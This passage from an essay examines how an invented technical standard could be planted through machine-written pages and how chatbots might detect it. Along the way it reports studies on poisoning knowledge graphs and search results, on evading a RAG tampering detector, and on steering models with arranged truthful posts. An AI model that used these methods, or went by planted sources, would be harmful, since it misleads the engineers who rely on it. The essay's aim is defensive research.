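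A knowledge graph is a weaker external record than a registry, because a drug may treat a disease even if no database records it, whereas Standard X cannot be a Body B standard unless Body B has approved it. Software had also compiled the main graph from medical papers, so false papers could get in. In *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues investigated whether someone could corrupt such a graph with machine-written papers. A graph compiled from journals could easily have picked up bixonimania from the article in Cureus.

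### Screening without an outside record

A developer might prefer a program that judges the retrieved pages on their own, since that would work for any subject. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built one and tested it on advice about secure programming, which is close to the subject of Standard X. Their "evaluation agent" reads the pages a chatbot has retrieved and the answer based on them, then calculates a trust score:

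T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the pages support the answer, C measures how well they agree with one another, and P measures how likely they are to have been tampered with. The program checks for signs of tampering, such as instructions to ignore other text, odd formatting and contradictions within a page. It rejects answers that score below 0.5 and lowers the score further when P is very high.

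The researchers wrote 40 rules based on two well-known security references, then altered 30% of them in different ways. The program caught every obvious false instruction they inserted and seven of the 12 rules in which they swapped a name or number. It missed every rule to which they added a contradicting statement or a misleading qualification, and its 85% accuracy in those two tests was no better than trusting everything. With only 12 altered rules per test, the exact percentages are uncertain, but Giri and colleagues found much the same pattern on general-knowledge questions, where the program caught none of the swapped names.

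They conclude that no tuning will fix this, because a well-made false statement contains nothing in its text to detect, and that the program needs outside knowledge. Planted pages about Standard X would probably score very high under this formula. If they supported the chatbot's answer and agreed with one another (F and C both 0.9) and contained nothing suspicious (P = 0.1), the score would be 0.90. An accurate page that contradicted them would lower C, so the answer could score lower when the chatbot had found that page than when it had found only planted ones.

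### Why a web search is a weaker check

Many chatbots can check a claim by searching the web, but whoever invented the standard can publish pages for the search to find. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) measured how much damage a single false page can do. They generated four fictional worlds with 15,476 articles on 77 websites, and 587 questions that GPT-5 mostly could not answer without searching. They then gave six models a search engine and put one false article at the top of the first results page.

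With a false article present, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and that of the reasoning model o3 fell from 48.4% to 16.7%. All the truthful articles were still available, and the models could search for up to 100 rounds. Yet GPT-5 used its tools an average of 6.61 times per question, compared with 6.45 without the false article. The models remained highly confident in their wrong answers. In one case, GPT-4o answered a question about edge computing standards by citing standards that existed only in the false article.

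People did much better with the same search engine, scoring 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from only one world, but their scores show that the answers could be found. GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and later models may do better.

Shah and Ozgur designed their worlds so that careful readers could find the truth. Several independent articles supported each true claim, while a false claim usually appeared in only one. A model that learned to look for corroboration would do better on this benchmark. With Standard X, the same habit would mislead it, because hundreds of pages would support the false claim and the evidence against it would be a missing entry in one registry. A coordinated set of documents can also imitate some of the benchmark's other clues, such as which sites cite one another.

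A model could still reach the right answer if it gave Body B's website more weight than any number of forum posts. In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models make such distinctions. They gave models documents written in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction, labelled each with its supposed web address, and told the models to ignore untrustworthy ones. The models never received more than two relevant documents, so the test concerns the quality of sources, not their number.

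When a reliable document contradicted an unreliable one, the better models usually chose correctly. For example, o3 failed in 1.5% to 5% of cases when the unreliable document came from Reddit. But when only an unreliable document had an answer, four of the five models in the published results repeated it more than 90% of the time. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the source. The models could rank the sources correctly when asked. One summary from Gemini noted that a piece of fan fiction was not a factual source, but still named a grant programme that appeared only in that story.

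This difference is crucial for Standard X because Body B won't have published a denial, so a chatbot that searches the web will find only the planted pages. The models did worst in that situation. The software that searches the registry should therefore report an empty result to the model as a sentence, such as "Body B's registry, searched today, contains no Standard X." The model would then have a reliable source that contradicts the planted ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman's findings suggest that this would help, though they did not test it and the models they studied date from 2025 or earlier.

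### Claims that a registry cannot settle

The inventor could also make up Body B and give it a website with a registry that lists Standard X, perhaps alongside 50 other invented standards to make Body B look established. The registry record would then be another planted document, and the check would depend on the second step, finding Body B on someone else's list. Small or new organisations might not be on any list, so an engineer who finds no trace of Body B shouldn't conclude that it's a fraud. But the engineer can still ask why its rules should apply, since anyone can write a document and call it a standard.

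The inventor might also explain a missing record by calling Standard X a draft, but drafts leave records too. The IETF publishes its Internet-Drafts, and ISO's *International Standards in process* is a monthly list of drafts that have reached the committee stage or later. A claim that Body B will soon publish Standard X is harder to disprove, but it gives the engineer no reason to follow the standard yet.

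Paywalls also limit this check. Anyone can read an RFC for free, but most ISO standards cost money. ISO's catalogue would confirm a real standard's number and title, but a free search would not show whether clause 7 contains the rule that a planted page attributes to it. An inventor could therefore attach a false requirement to a real standard. If a chatbot has confirmed only the number and title, it should tell the engineer so, and the engineer could ask a colleague or library with a copy to look up the clause.

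Many specifications come from companies and never go through a standards body. A cloud provider may define its own log format, for example, and its documentation is then the authority on that format. The engineer can look for the specification on the company's website, but companies move and delete old pages, and few keep a full list of what they have published. A missing page is therefore weak evidence that the specification is fictitious, perhaps no stronger than in the 50% row of the table of odds. Some specifications are private, such as the rules a bank sets for its suppliers, and no public search could confirm those.

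### A model too confident to check

Even a perfect registry helps only if the chatbot consults it. A chatbot that has learned about Standard X in training may answer immediately, as it would with any familiar fact. Slocum and colleagues found that models defended implanted facts when challenged, and the models in Shah and Ozgur's experiment searched barely more when their sources conflicted. A rule that the chatbot should check whenever it is unsure would therefore miss the most important cases, in which it is confident about a fictitious standard.

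A better rule would have the software look up a standard whenever a draft answer names one, before the engineer sees the answer and however confident the model is. Shah and Ozgur make a similar point about their own results: developers can force an agent to follow a checking procedure, whereas people have to remember theirs. Looking up a name in a stored list takes a fraction of a second, while the evaluation agent that Giri and colleagues tested added almost 15 seconds to each answer.

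However, this rule works only when there is a name to look up. If an engineer asks for a logging program, the chatbot might use the format from Standard X without mentioning the standard. The software would then have to recognise the format itself, perhaps by testing whether the program's timestamps fit RFC 3339. That is practical for timestamps, but developers could hardly write such a test for every engineering rule.

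### True statements that suggest a false one

A registry check also works less well when every statement is true but together they suggest a false conclusion. Suppose several pages correctly report that Body B has a committee on log files, that it recently published a document about timestamps, and that several companies have since changed their log formats. A reader might conclude that Body B now requires the new format. Each statement would pass a check even if the document is an optional guide and the companies changed their formats for other reasons.

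In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of deception with rumours from six news events on Twitter. They had language models arrange truthful fragments into posts that suggested a rumour without stating it as fact. In one example, some posts about a siege in a Sydney café mentioned hostages and others mentioned 13 people. The model reading them concluded that there were 13 hostages.

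Twelve of the 14 models tested accepted more than 65% of 1,090 rumours. Having several copies of a model vote hardly helped, because the copies tended to make the same mistake. With majority voting, the copies accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, and a separate model that reviewed the posts and the copies' reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. Asking two smaller models to reason step by step made them accept more rumours.

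The researchers then built a monitor that checks whether any single post, if accurate, would establish the claim. A language model labels each post as establishing the claim, merely making it plausible, undermining it or having no bearing on it. The monitor raises an alarm if the posts strongly promote the claim but none of them establishes it. It did so for 91.1% of the misleading sets and 4.4% of ordinary sets of posts about the same events. Giving the monitor's assessment to four models made their decisions 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate.

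Some true claims follow only from several pieces of evidence together. When the researchers used the same method to assemble posts about claims that weren't rumours, only 38.8% of the sets contained a post that established the claim by itself. Hu and colleagues' monitor would probably raise many false alarms on sets like these.

Requiring direct evidence makes more sense for standards than for news. A body approves a standard in a single act and records it in one place, so there is little need to infer it from other sources. The person checking has to look up the conclusion that Body B requires this format, as well as the statements that led to it. If no document from Body B contains the requirement, other true statements don't establish it, however many point towards it.

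### When engineers adopt the invention

The check becomes harder to interpret if people start using Standard X. Engineers and software companies could adopt it in good faith until thousands of programs write log timestamps in the invented format. Body B's registry would still have no entry, but an engineer reading those logs would need to know the format, and a chatbot's answer that no such standard exists would not help.

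By then, the original claim has become several questions with different answers. Body B did not issue Standard X on the date given in the planted pages, and later use doesn't change that. Many programs do support the format, and the evidence for this is in the programs. Whether an engineer's logs must follow it depends on the job. A supplier whose contract names Standard X may have to comply with it, wherever it came from.

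Useful formats often spread before any organisation approves them. Programs had been exchanging syslog messages for years when RFC 3164, an informational document, described their behaviour in 2001. The Proposed Standard by Gerhards followed in 2009. Programmers adopted syslog because they found it useful, but they would have adopted Standard X in the belief that Body B required it.

Body B might eventually notice how many programs use the format and decide to issue it as a standard. The format would then meet the official definition, with consensus and the approval of a recognised body, even though the consensus grew out of a falsehood. A search of the registry would find a matching name, number and format, so the planted pages would seem to have been right unless someone checked the dates. If Body B approved Standard X in 2031, a page from 2026 that described it as already issued was false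 when the inventor wrote it. A chatbot that compared the two dates could tell the engineer this and still recommend the format.
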